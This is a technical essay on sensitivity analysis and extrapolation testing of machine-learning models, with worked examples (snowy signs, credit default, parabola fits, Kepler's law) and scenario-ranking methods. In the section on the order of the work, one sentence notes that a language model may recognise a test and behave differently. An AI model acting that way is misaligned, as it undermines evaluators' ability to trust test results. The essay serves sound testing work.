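# Sensitivity analysis of machine-learning models: testing behaviour in scenarios that the training data does not cover

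## What sensitivity analysis tests, and why a good test score is not enough

Sensitivity analysis is the study of how a model's output responds to deliberate changes in its inputs. Engineers have long used it on models of rivers, reactors and economies. In machine learning, testers give a finished model inputs that they have chosen, varied or simulated, to find out how it will behave in situations that its data does not cover. The usual tests largely leave those situations out because of how engineers make and score the models.

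### What a held-out test measures

A machine-learning model is a function that takes a list of inputs, $x$, and returns an output, $f(x)$. A credit model takes a customer's credit limit, recent bills and recent payments, and returns a probability that the customer will default next month. An image classifier takes the colour values of some pixels and returns a label. To build a model, an engineer picks a flexible family of functions with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and collects training data, which consists of examples with known correct answers, $y$. The engineer then runs a program that adjusts the parameters until the average error on those examples is small.

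A small error on the training data proves little, since a flexible enough function can reproduce its examples, flukes included, and do badly on everything else. So engineers keep some examples out of training and measure the error on those afterwards. This is the held-out test. Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis*, write down the quantity that it estimates. Suppose that all the examples, for training and testing alike, are independent draws from one unknown distribution $P$, and let $L$ be a penalty for a wrong output. The generalisation error is then

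$$\mathrm{GE} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[L(f(x),y)\right],$$

the average penalty over fresh draws from $P$. The held-out test estimates this well. With 10,000 test examples and a true error rate of 1%, the standard error of the estimate is about a tenth of a percentage point. But the quantity is an average, and it is an average over $P$, the source that happened to supply the examples.

Suppose a classifier identifies speed limits from photographs of signs. Its test set has 10,000 photographs, ten of which show a sign half covered in snow. The classifier gets all ten wrong, along with 90 of the others, and scores 99.0%. If it had got the snowy signs right, it would have scored 99.1%, a difference no bigger than the sampling error. Removing the snowy photographs would also raise the score to 99.1%. A smaller test set might not include any. If snowy signs make up 0.1% of the source, more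 than a third of random samples of 1,000 photographs will contain none. In a mountain town where 30% of the signs are snowy in January, the classifier's accuracy would be about 69%, even though the testing was done correctly.

Real models fail in this pattern, often because they have learned a shortcut that works for most examples. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists image textures, backgrounds, rare words and clinical rules of thumb among the shortcuts that researchers have found. A standard example is Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which waterbirds mostly appear in front of water and land birds in front of land. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) started from a classifier whose average accuracy hid a score of only 57.3% on its worst group. Kumar applied a fixed disturbance to each training photograph and, without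 using group labels, checked whether the prediction flipped. It flipped far more often for the birds that broke the pattern, which the classifier had fitted one by one, than for the birds that followed it. Giving the photographs whose predictions flipped more weight in training raised accuracy on the worst group to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% for a method that used the true group labels.

A good average score is even less reliable as a guide when the data comes from a new source. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT as saying that even when researchers train models on large amounts of data and choose the one with the best average, that model could be the worst one for 6 to 75 percent of the data in a new setting. This range is too wide to predict how any particular model will perform, but the finding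 is evidence against the common assumption that the model with the best average is at least a safe choice for everybody.

Where a failure can kill someone, a held-out test would have to be impractically large to show that a model is reliable enough. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) compares the best classifier's 97.0% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, with the error rate of one in a billion that engineers commonly expect of a safety-critical system. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence by random testing alone would take about three billion independent trials without an error. The report finds that current machine-learning components rely on statistical assumptions that discount rare events.

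Testers can construct rare cases instead of waiting for them to occur. Virginia Tech's *Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations* (2025) describes researchers who, guided by doctors, generated test cases for serious medical conditions and gave them to models that predict deaths in hospital. The models failed to detect 66% of the injuries.

### Two traditions

The engineering tradition is older. *The Future of Sensitivity Analysis* (Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues, 2021) traces it to the design of experiments, a family of statistical methods from the early 20th century for learning the effects of several variables efficiently when trials are costly and their results noisy. In the 1970s and 1980s, computers became common enough for scientists to run mathematical models on them, and scientists needed to know which of a model's many uncertain inputs mattered and which they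 could fix at a convenient value. Unlike a field trial, a program normally returns the same output whenever it is run on the same inputs, so there is no noise to average away and every run can test a new point. In 1993 Ilya Sobol' set out the full framework for dividing the variation in a model's output among its inputs. The field's best-known sensitivity indices, which measure how much of that variation is due to each input, are named after him. The European Union now requires sensitivity analysis when officials assess policies.

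Machine-learning practitioners came to the same activity from software debugging and model validation. *Ideas on interpreting machine learning* (Hall, Ambati and Phan, 2017) called it "perhaps the most important validation technique" beyond the traditional checks, because of the shape of the functions that machine learning produces. In a linear model, each input has one coefficient, which gives the effect of changing that input from any starting value, so reading the coefficients is enough to know how the model responds everywhere. In most machine-learned functions, the output can rise over one stretch of an input and fall over the next, by amounts that depend on all the other inputs, and a minor change can move a prediction drastically. Reading the parameters of such a function does not help much, so one has to try different inputs and see how the output changes.

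In *Why you should care about debugging machine learning models*, Hall and Burt (2019) summarize sensitivity analysis as "simulate data that you find interesting and see what a model predicts". The tester can do this informally, search systematically for inputs with striking outputs, plot the output while one or two inputs vary, or feed in random values. Hall and Burt list sensitivity analysis alongside three other ways of finding faults: studying the model's errors on known cases, comparing it with a simpler, trusted benchmark model, and auditing its security. Studying errors requires true outcomes, so it can only cover things that have already happened. Sensitivity analysis can cover any case the tester chooses to simulate, but there is no recorded outcome to check the prediction against. Hall and Burt don't explain what makes data interesting, although deciding that is a good part of the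 skill.

### The credit-default search

Hall and Burt use a model of credit-card default as their example. In the search results they show, low values for a customer's two most recent payments go with "strikingly high probabilities of default". Hall (2019) published code for a search of this kind, which is worth reading closely both for what the search found and because its results are easy to overinterpret.

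The data cover 30,000 card customers in Taiwan in 2005, with 23 inputs for each. Hall trained a model made of many decision trees on 20,946 of them and held out the other 9,054. On the held-out customers, the model scored an AUC of 0.78, which means it gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen non-defaulter about 78% of the time. Hall then took one customer, aged 24, with a credit limit of 40,000 Taiwan dollars and a latest bill two months overdue. The model put this customer's probability of default at 0.595. Hall kept 19 inputs fixed and created 10,000 variants of the customer by using every combination of ten values for each of the other four inputs (two repayment statuses and the two latest payment amounts).

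The predictions ranged from 0.027 to 0.609. The highest came from variants with long delays and no payments. Hall also reports that low payments alone could produce high predictions, and warns that an attacker might use this to get someone else's credit refused.

The code supports a weaker statement than that. For each pair of payment amounts, the plot shows the highest prediction over all the repayment statuses in the search, including the worst, so a peak at low payments does not separate the effect of paying little from the effect of paying late. The grid is also coarse. Its values for the latest payment start at zero and rise in steps of about 105,700 Taiwan dollars, whereas three quarters of the customers had paid roughly 5,000 or less. "Low" therefore means zero, and every other value is more than twice this customer's credit limit. Only 100 of the 10,000 variants keep both payments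 within the limit, and Hall remarks that payments above it are probably unrealistic. The search moved the prediction almost entirely downwards from its starting value of 0.595, raising it by at most 0.014.

A simpler test in the same notebook gave a clearer result. Hall blanked out the latest month's repayment status for every held-out customer, and the average prediction was 0.165. That is the same as for the lowest value on the status scale, and below the 0.175 for customers marked as having paid duly. A missing status might mean a broken data feed or a customer with something to hide, but the model scores it as the safest status. No held-out test drawn from these data could have revealed this, because none of the 30,000 customers had a blank status. Hall comments that a model will generate a prediction for any valid input, whether or not it learned anything meaningful about such input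 in training.

### One subject under two names

Scholbeck and colleagues argue that interpreting a machine-learning model is a form of sensitivity analysis, because the methods typically feed altered inputs to the trained function and summarise the outputs. They complain that machine-learning researchers, working largely apart from the older field, rebuilt some of its tools without crediting it. In 1948 Hoeffding showed how to split a function of many inputs into a sum of terms for single inputs, pairs of inputs and so on, and Sobol' indices are based on this decomposition. Machine-learning researchers redeveloped the approach in 2001 as partial dependence, the average prediction as one input varies. Ablation analysis, which changes a system's settings one after another and records the performance at each step, closely resembles the engineers' one-factor-at-a-time designs. Engineers had also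 been studying inputs in groups for decades before machine-learning researchers did.

Testers can borrow two working habits from the older field: screening many inputs with a method that needs little computation before using a more demanding one on a few, and asking at the start what the model is for and what it assumes. Scholbeck and colleagues do not claim that every method of interpretation fits their scheme, but the common ones seem to. A tester who knows only the machine-learning packages is missing useful tools.

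However, not all of the engineers' methods carry over unchanged to machine learning. There is some reason to expect a model built from physical laws to hold wherever those laws do, so an engineer can reasonably spread test points evenly over the whole input space. A learned model is based only on its training examples, whose inputs depend on one another. Big payments seldom go with small credit limits, for instance, so large regions of the input space hold few or no examples. The region where examples do occur is called the support of the data, and producing an output for an input outside it is extrapolation. Scholbeck and colleagues describe such outputs both as accurate reports of what the model does and as reflecting no process in the world. Someone who hopes to learn about credit risk from the model should therefore test it only within the support, while testing outside it is necessary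 to find out what the model will do with a strange application.

### Local and global analysis

A local analysis examines the model around a single point, usually by changing one input slightly and holding the rest fixed. A global analysis varies all the inputs together across their whole range, treating them as random quantities with stated distributions. The two can disagree. Suppose a model returns the product of its two inputs, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$, and the analysis starts where both are zero. Changing either input alone leaves the output at zero, so a one-at-a-time analysis shows no influence from either, but changing both to 1 raises the output to 1. Razavi and colleagues report that critics fault local analysis for this, because analysts have used it well beyond the narrow circumstances that suit it. Hall's grid search falls between the two, since it varied four inputs together but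 only around one customer.

Global analysis has no single agreed definition, and its results depend on the distributions that the analyst assumes. Most global indices are averages, so if a model fails only in a small part of the input space, an index computed over the whole space can fail to reveal the problem, for the same reason that the test score did not reveal the problem with snowy signs. A tester looking for rare failures therefore needs local probes at well-chosen points as well as a global analysis.

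In causal studies "sensitivity analysis" commonly means something different, a check on how far a hidden common cause could account for an apparent effect.

### The order of the work

The tester first chooses scenarios, which are inputs or sequences of inputs that represent situations the model might meet. The tester measures how far each scenario is from the training data, then varies the inputs around it and records how the output changes. If the existing data include something close to the feared situation, the tester can withhold that part, retrain the model without it and score the model on the real outcomes in the withheld data. If no outcomes exist, the tester has to judge the response by other standards, such as an expected relation (a statement, made before the test, of how the output should change) or the response of a benchmark model. For systems that act over time, such as driving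 software, the tester searches for failures in a simulator that reacts to what the model does. For language models, the tester constructs or replays situations, but a model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it. Finally, somebody has to decide whether to deploy the model, restrict its use or send it back.

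## How models behave outside their training data

Training pulls a model's output towards the correct answers in the region that the training data cover. Outside that region, the output depends mostly on the kind of function that the engineer chose before training. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) illustrates this with a toy regression that compares four methods. Beyond the training interval, each method's predictions and error bands follow its own assumptions. For the common types of model, these assumptions are simple enough that a tester can often work out the output by hand.

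### One curve, six models

Suppose the true relation is $y=x^2$, the training inputs are spread evenly between −3 and 3, and a user asks about $x=6$, where the correct answer is 36.

| Model | Behaviour past the last example | Prediction at $x=6$ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | keeps its slope | 3 |
| Tree whose last cell is $[2.5,3]$ | repeats the last cell's value | about 7.6 |
| ReLU network through the curve's points at 2.5 and 3 | continues its last straight piece | 25.5 |
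| Tanh network | levels off | depends on the fit |
| Gaussian process with a prior mean of 0 | returns to the prior mean | near 0, if 6 is far enough away |
| Quadratic | continues the parabola | 36 |

The straight line, $f(x)=a+bx$, has the same slope everywhere. Because the parabola is symmetric about zero, the least-squares slope is 0 and the intercept is the average of $x^2$ over the training range, which is 3. A held-out test would reveal the poor fit, since the model's typical error is about 2.7 even on inputs within that range. The more flexible models can fit the training range arbitrarily closely, so their test scores don't show how they will behave at 6.

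A regression tree sorts inputs into cells by yes-or-no questions, such as whether $x$ is above 2.5, and returns the average training target of the cell. The average of $x^2$ over $[2.5,3]$ is about 7.6. The questions have the same answers for inputs of 2.7, 6 and 6,000, so all three fall into the same cell and get the same output. An average cannot exceed the largest number that goes into it, so a single tree never predicts above its largest training target. Most tree models in practical use are boosted ensembles, which add up the outputs of many trees, and for these the limit is only approximate. But when Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Global tree forecasters collapse at the hierarchical aggregate*, gave 48 fitted ensembles inputs far above the training range, the highest output was 0.95 times the largest training target.

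Islam and Mohammed encountered the problem in a forecasting system for an online marketplace. They trained the model on the monthly spending of 5,658 individual buyers, then used it to forecast the marketplace total. That total was about eight times the largest value for any single buyer, so even a forecast equal to that largest value would have missed 87.5% of it. The actual forecast was even lower, 30 to 50 times below the total, because the model's outermost cells hold averages of large values rather than the largest value.

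A neural network passes weighted sums of its inputs through a simple function, usually over several layers. In a ReLU network this function is $\max(0,z)$, which is flat below zero and rises in a straight line above it, so the network's output consists of straight pieces that meet at corners. Suppose the corners lie on the parabola $y=x^2$ at every half unit between −3 and 3. The last piece runs from 6.25 at $x=2.5$ to 9 at $x=3$, a slope of 5.5. Extending it to $x=6$ gives a prediction of $9+3\times5.5=25.5$, which is 10.5 below the true value of 36, even though the error inside the training range never exceeds 0.0625. Adding corners barely helps, because the slope of the last piece can only approach 6, the slope of the parabola at 3. The prediction at 6 therefore approaches 27, however much data the engineer collects between −3 and 3.

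In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that the output of a trained two-layer ReLU network approaches a straight line along every direction from the origin. The error in the slope shrinks in proportion to one over the distance from the origin. With several inputs, each direction has its own slope. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network and infinitesimal training steps, so they also trained ordinary networks of various depths and widths and fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training range. The lines accounted for more than 99% of the variation in every case.

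The tanh function flattens at −1 and 1, so the output of a network built from it levels off once all its units are near one of those limits. The level is hard to predict. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained a network of sigmoid units (a sigmoid is a shifted and rescaled tanh) on the same parabola over the same range. Its output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the largest training target was 9. They also tried GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models. Between −6 and 6, the GELU network followed the parabola more closely than the sigmoid and ReLU networks did, but at $x=200$ it returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000. A model that does well just outside the range of its training data may therefore still be badly wrong further out.

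A Gaussian process treats the unknown function as random, with values that are correlated at neighbouring inputs. The engineer supplies a prior mean $m(x)$, which is the prediction in the absence of data, and a kernel $k(x,x')$, which states how the correlation between two inputs depends on where they are. For training inputs $X$ with targets $y$, the prediction is

$$\mu(x)=m(x)+k(x,X)\left[K+\sigma^2 I\right]^{-1}\left(y-m(X)\right),$$

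where $K$ holds the kernel's values for all pairs of training inputs and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. With the usual kernels, $k(x,X)$ shrinks towards zero as $x$ moves away from the data. The second term vanishes and the prior mean is left, along with the full prior variance. The prior mean need not be a constant. Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees*, put a Gaussian process with a fitted mean into each cell of a tree and shifted the prediction towards it as an input moved away from the cell's examples. On synthetic data with a rising trend, the ordinary tree went flat and the combined model went on rising. The continued rise still came from the fitted mean and kernel, since there were no examples out there.

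Why does a network's output not fade in the same way? Domingos showed in 2020 that if a model learns by very small gradient steps, its prediction is a sum over the training examples. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extend the result to the randomised training that engineers actually use. In its simplest form it is

$$f_T(x)=f_0(x)+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\int_0^T r_i(t)\,K_t(x,x_i)\,dt .$$

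Here $f_t$ is the model at time $t$ of a training run that ends at $T$, and $r_i(t)$ is the remaining error on example $i$ at that time (strictly, minus the slope of the training penalty with respect to the output). Each example contributes its error, weighted by $K_t(x,x_i)$, the inner product of the model's gradients at $x$ and $x_i$. This weight measures a kind of similarity other than closeness. In a GELU network, for instance, part of the gradient is proportional to the input, so the weight can grow as $x$ moves away from every example.

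Real data show the same patterns. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested whether models trained on buildings with up to 25% glazing could predict the heating load at 40%. The observed average was 25.4 kWh/m². Two tree-based methods predicted 22.8, the value they had learned at 25%. An ensemble of neural networks continued the upward trend to 24.5, while a Gaussian process turned back towards its prior mean and predicted 21.9. The networks did well here because the true trend continued. Averaged over all seven of the study's datasets, the same kind of ensemble had one of the two largest errors outside the training conditions, 36% of the target's range, against 18% to 19% for the tree-based methods. The tree-based methods probably had smaller errors because their predictions stay near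 values that have occurred before.

### What an explanation is worth elsewhere

A linear model's coefficients fully describe how the model responds to its inputs, at any distance from the training data. They may not describe the world accurately. For example, the straight line's slope of 0 matches the parabola's slope only at the parabola's lowest point.

Explanations of a non-linear model hold only where the analyst measured them. Rocha and colleagues write a ReLU network as $f(x)=W_i x+b_i$ inside region $i$, so its coefficients apply only in that region and change at the border. Reversals are easy to miss for the same reason. The slope of $x^2$ is 4 at $x=2$ and −4 at $x=-2$, but an analyst whose data began at $x=1$ would report that the output always rises with the input. Interactions are even easier to miss because they depend on several inputs at once. If the output is $x_1x_2$, an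 extra unit of $x_1$ adds $x_2$. An analyst who has only seen $x_2$ between 0 and 1 would call the effect of $x_1$ small, but at $x_2=10$ each extra unit of $x_1$ adds 10. The interaction measured in the narrow range does not show whether a model that learned the product there would continue it correctly outside that range.

Testers should be especially suspicious of a flat response. If a tester varied the glazing from 30% to 40% in Lawal and colleagues' tree models, the output would not change, and the sensitivity index for glazing would be zero. In their Gaussian process, more glazing would appear to reduce the need for heating. Both results would describe the model accurately but mislead a designer who acted on them. Before calling a model robust to an input, the tester should check whether the response becomes flat where the training data ends.

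An input can lie outside the support of the training data even when each of its values is well within its individual range, because the data may not cover that combination of values. Xu and colleagues proved that a wide two-layer ReLU network, given enough data, recovers a linear relation everywhere if the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. When they removed some directions, by holding one input constant during training or restricting some inputs to one sign, the errors outside the training data became much larger, although the relation was still linear and an ordinary linear regression would need much less variety. They give the example of a photograph collection in which camels appear only in deserts. A photograph of a camel on grass lies outside the support even if camels and grass are both familiar, so a measure of distance from the data has to take account of combinations.

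### Confidence far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for a large class of classifiers, confidence eventually rises to certainty as inputs move away from the training data. Testers therefore cannot rely on low confidence to identify inputs that the training data does not cover.

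A ReLU classifier computes a score $f_k(x)$ for each class $k$ and converts the scores to confidences with the softmax function, $e^{f_k(x)}/\sum_r e^{f_r(x)}$. Multiplying an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$ moves it outwards along a ray from the origin. The network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, so the ray eventually enters a region that it never leaves. In that region each score is a straight-line function of $\alpha$. Unless two classes tie for the steepest slope, the gap between the highest score and each of the others grows linearly with $\alpha$. The softmax depends on the exponentials of these gaps, so the leading class's confidence tends to 1. With two classes and a gap of 0.5 times the distance from the origin, the confidence is 73% at a distance of 2, 99.3% at 10 and 99.995% at 20.

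The theorem holds for almost every direction as long as no two classes have identical weights within a region. A rule that rejects low-confidence outputs will not catch these inputs. Temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by a constant, will not help either, because the network still reaches the same high confidence farther from the data. This overconfidence comes from the form of the network. In a radial basis function network, by contrast, each score is a sum of bump-shaped functions centred on training examples, so all the scores fall towards zero far from the data and the network rates the classes as equally likely.

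The theorem requires $\alpha$ to grow without limit, but pixel values have a maximum, so Hein and colleagues note that it does not directly apply to images. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found nearly the opposite pattern in image and text models. On eight datasets, they measured how easily a small classifier could separate the new inputs from the training data. The easier it was, the closer the networks' outputs came to one constant, roughly the best single output to give for every input. For a classifier, this is the mix of classes in the training data, which is a cautious output. Kang and colleagues trace the drift to the later layers, where unfamiliar inputs produce weaker internal signals, so the network's built-in constants largely determine the output. They also found exceptions, such as adversarial inputs, which an attacker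 has altered to cause an error.

The two results concern inputs that differ from the training data in different ways. Hein and colleagues scale an input up without limit, whereas a rotated digit or a sketch of a dog has unusual content but pixel values in the normal range. Hein and colleagues' result is the more relevant warning for a table of incomes or engine loads, where a value can be ten times larger than any in training. For images and text, there is some reason to expect cautious predictions, but not enough to rely on without a test.

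Engineers can use a network's drift towards a constant output on unfamiliar inputs to make it abstain. Kang and colleagues trained models to predict a reward of 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, guessing earns −3.5 on average, so a network whose predictions drift towards the average reward for each option will abstain.

Regression models report confidence as an interval that should contain the true value, say, 95% of the time. Lawal and colleagues compared 12 methods for producing such intervals. Under conditions similar to the training data, the conformal methods, which use held-out examples to set the interval's width, covered at least 94.6% of the true values on every dataset. Under the most severe shifts, the 11 methods that always return an interval covered between 40% and 75% on average. In the heating example,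 several tree-based methods covered only 2% to 4%, because the interval, like the prediction, had stopped changing. Gaussian processes covered the most, but their intervals were wide. On one ship dataset, a Gaussian process covered every true value with intervals twice as wide as the target's entire range, which Lawal and colleagues call "a correct but useless statement". The twelfth method could return no interval, and did so on 85% of the points.

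### Why more data from the same range may not help

A process might follow $x^2$ up to $x=3$ and then stay at 9, as the level in a tank can stop rising once it reaches an overflow pipe. Between −3 and 3, this process generates exactly the same data as $x^2$, so no amount of data from that range can show which process produced it, even though the two differ by 27 at $x=6$.

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, prove a more general result for processes that nearly agree. Let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be two processes whose root-mean-square difference over the training inputs is at most $\varepsilon$. One of them generates $n$ independent examples, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to each output. A tester then applies any rule $T$ to the examples to guess which process it was. Whatever the rule,

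$$\min_{k\in\{1,2\}}\Pr\left[T \text{ picks } k \text{ when } P_k \text{ is true}\right]\le\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt n\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(u)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $u$.

The proof uses the fact that a rule's success rate on its harder process cannot exceed its average over the two processes. For given inputs, each process implies a list of $n$ outputs, and the best possible rule picks the list closer to the observations. That rule succeeds with probability $\Phi(S/2\sigma)$, where $S$ is the distance between the two lists. The average of $S^2$ over random draws of the inputs is at most $n\varepsilon^2$. Because the success probability is an increasing, concave function of $S^2$, its average is at most $\Phi(\sqrt{n}\varepsilon/2\sigma)$.

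With 1,000 examples, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\sigma=0.5$, the argument of $\Phi$ is 0.316 and the bound is 0.62. Any rule therefore correctly identifies at least one of the two processes no more than about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This limit applies to training error, cross-validation and held-out tests if their examples come from the training range. Raising the bound to 95% would take about 27,000 examples, and for any sample size there are other pairs of processes that agree even more closely.

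The bound does not limit how far apart the processes may be outside the range. It also applies only to data from inside the range. A few examples from just past the edge, where the processes begin to differ, can be more useful than thousands from inside. The bound also helps to explain why models with equal test scores can disagree about an unfamiliar input. Testers can use such disagreement as a warning sign.

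### When built-in structure helps

When several continuations fit the training data, something other than the data determines which one a model follows. Aguilar and colleagues show that the form of the input can make a large difference. They trained a network with five hidden layers of 256 tanh units to reproduce $\sin x$ between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, then tested it between $\pi$ and $3\pi$. They did the same with an identical network that received the pair $(\sin x,\cos x)$ instead of $x$. Both networks had an error of 0.3% inside the training range. Outside it, the error rose to 155.9% for the network given $x$ and stayed at 0.3% for the network given the pair.

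These data had no noise, so the bound does not apply to them (with $\sigma$ near zero, it permits certain success). In principle, exact data are enough to distinguish a sine from any specified alternative that differs from it at the observed points, but training did not produce the right continuation. One of the successful network's two inputs was already the answer, and adding $2\pi$ to $x$ leaves both inputs unchanged, so the test range contained nothing new. The experiment shows how much a correct assumption helps when the experimenters supply it.

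Pretraining can also give a model a built-in preference for certain patterns. TimesFM, a forecasting model that its developers had trained on many other time series, received the sine data without further training and continued it with an error of 8.9%. Aguilar and colleagues then gave it data from a ninth-degree polynomial that stays within about 1% of the sine in the training range and reaches about 796 at $3\pi$, where the sine is zero. TimesFM again continued with something close to a sine, so the preference that suited the sine data made its forecast for the polynomial almost completely wrong.

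Rocha and colleagues propose two conditions for successful extrapolation. The model's family of functions must contain the true process, and the data must determine which member of the family it is. A ReLU network can represent $|x|$ exactly, and it extrapolates with almost no error if the training range includes the corner at zero. It can also represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but training data that cover only three teeth contain no information about the other 47.

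Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's orbital period to its distance from its star and the star's mass, is a good real-world test. Aguilar and colleagues trained models on 1,881 known planets that orbit their stars at less than half the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and tested them on 481 planets further out. A neural network given distance and mass directly had an error of 6.9% on orbits within the training range and 79.0% on the distant ones. The law becomes linear when the variables are converted to logarithms. A linear regression on the logarithms had an error of 3.8% on the distant planets, and found exponents of 1.493 for distance and −0.493 for mass, close to the theoretical 1.5 and −0.5. A neural network given the same logarithms still had an error of 60.9% on the distant planets. Converting the data to logarithms did not help much without a model that reliably extrapolates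 linear relationships.

A model can also extrapolate poorly when the structure built into it is only partly correct. Aguilar and colleagues tested this on a periodic function of several inputs, using a periodic representation whose frequency was wrong by 10%. The error outside the range was 0.258, compared with 0.008 for the exact frequency and 0.554 for no representation. Inside the range, the wrong frequency performed slightly better than the exact one. When four inputs acted jointly and only some were treated correctly, the error was 0.503 to 0.599, compared with 0.353 when none were treated.

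An engineer can also build the structure into the network. Xu and colleagues studied graph neural networks, which repeatedly update each node of a graph using information from its neighbours. The shortest distance to a node can be found by adding each neighbour's distance to the length of the connecting edge, then taking the minimum of these sums. If taking the minimum is a fixed step in the network, the learned part only has to represent the addition, which a ReLU network can extend beyond the training data. If the fixed step is a sum instead, the learned part has to approximate the minimum, and the approximation is accurate only near the training data. With suitable architectures and training data, Xu and colleagues' networks predicted well on graphs of sizes that were not in the training data.

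For images, removing an irrelevant difference may be enough to restore a model's performance on data from a new source. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network to find tumours in tissue photographs from three hospitals. At a fourth hospital, which stains its samples differently, the AUC was 0.754, down from 0.998 on the original source. Converting all the photographs to one set of stain colours raised it to 0.984, and a simpler standardisation of each photograph worked equally well. An arbitrary fixed change of colours lowered it to 0.631.

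Extrapolation is harder when the process itself changes character outside the range of the training data. In *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression*, Wei, Zampetakis and Sous (2026) trained models on data from one side of a physical transition and tested them on the other. In one of their five cases, the energy of a magnet has a single minimum above a critical temperature and two below it, and the models were trained only on the higher temperatures. Polynomials recovered the two minima, as did Gaussian processes with kernels built from several parts, which need not fade with distance as standard kernels do. Neural networks did not, even with physical constraints built in. In the standard theory, this energy is a fourth-degree polynomial in the magnetisation, so the polynomial models could represent it exactly, which helps explain their success. The results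 were different for heat flow in a fluid warmed from below, where an ordinary neural network had the lowest error of all the methods on the temperature profile, even though it did not recover the structure of the unseen phase.

Wei and colleagues also calculate how much a model's error can grow outside the training region. For a chosen family of functions, they find the largest possible ratio of the mean squared error in the new region to that in the training region, which requires no outcomes from the new region. In the parabola example, the possible error increases with the model's flexibility. If a model has a root-mean-square error of 0.1 between −3 and 3, its error at $x=6$ could be as large as 1.3 for a quadratic, 4.7 for a cubic and about 240 for a polynomial of degree six. These limits hold only if the true curve also belongs to the chosen family, which data from between −3 and 3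 cannot confirm.

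## Choosing scenarios and measuring how far they lie from the data

A tester who knows how a type of model extrapolates must still use judgement to choose which inputs to try, and must find out which of them lie outside the training data. Measuring their distance from the data is mostly calculation, but common measures can give conflicting results for the same input.

### Where scenarios come from

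Suppose a grid operator uses a model to forecast a city's electricity demand from the weather, the calendar and the load of a few large customers. The easiest scenarios to write test the limits of each input. For temperature, the tester tries the lowest and highest values in the training data, values just beyond them, and the most extreme values the software accepts.

Testers can also draw scenarios from the stated conditions of use, the circumstances in which the developer says the model is fit for use. If the developer promises forecasts from −20°C to 40°C but the training data run from −8°C to 34°C, the promise is without evidence below −8°C and above 34°C. Developers often state the conditions too vaguely for this comparison (for example, "normal operation"), in which case the tester should ask for numbers before testing anything.

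Past shocks, such as a heatwave, a strike or a lockdown, show how inputs change together in a crisis. A tester who makes up a lockdown scenario might lower factories' electricity use but forget that households use more power during the day. Replaying the inputs recorded during a real lockdown avoids that mistake, but it tests the model on an unseen situation only if that lockdown was not in the training data.

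Incident records contain combinations of conditions that testers are unlikely to think of. *Combinatorial Software Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2009) describes a review by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology of 15 years of medical device recalls. One error occurred only when four individually unremarkable conditions coincided: the device had administered a demand dose, 31 days had elapsed, the pump time was unchanged and the battery was charged. However, records include only the failures that somebody noticed and reported, so they may omit a problem such as a forecast that is 4% too low all summer.

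Experts are good at spotting whole environments that the data do not cover. Meyer and Pebesma (2021) point out in *Predicting into unknown space?* that global environmental maps often leave out Antarctica, probably because their makers know that the models cannot apply there. An expert would also object to applying a lowland model to high mountains. Unfamiliar combinations of ordinary values are much harder to spot, and Meyer and Pebesma consider expert judgement unreliable for them.

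A tester can look for such combinations by cross-tabulating the inputs and listing the empty cells, of which there are usually many. In *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?*, Yousefzadeh and Cao (2022) examined a standard census dataset with 32,561 training examples and 16,281 test examples. For 7% of the people in the test set, no training example had the same combination of gender, race, country of origin, marital status and class of work. Kuhn and colleagues describe how ordinary software can run for months without trouble, then fail when new customers' records contain an unusual combination of values. For systems with a simulator, an automated search can add scenarios that none of these sources would supply.

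### Ranking scenarios and writing down expectations

These sources produce more scenarios than anyone can examine, so the tester has to rank them by how plausible each one is and how much harm a wrong output would do. The simplest measure is expected harm, the frequency of the scenario times the damage. Suppose a bad forecast would cost €10,000 in a scenario that occurs about once a year, and €20 million in one that occurs about once in 50 years. The expected harm is €10,000 a year for the common scenario and €400,000 a year for the rare one. Nobody can estimate a frequency of once in 50 years accurately, but even if the true frequency were once in 500 years, the rare scenario would still rank higher, at €40,000 a year. It seems sensible to drop a severe scenario only if its expected harm would be small even at the highest frequency an expert would defend.

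A scenario is plausible here if its inputs could reach the model, even if what they describe could not happen in the world. No city will have an air temperature of 85°C, but a broken sensor can report that value. Many artificial inputs could never reach the model. A rule excluding such inputs would have removed most of the variants in Hall's credit-card search before the model ran, because their payments were unrealistically large.

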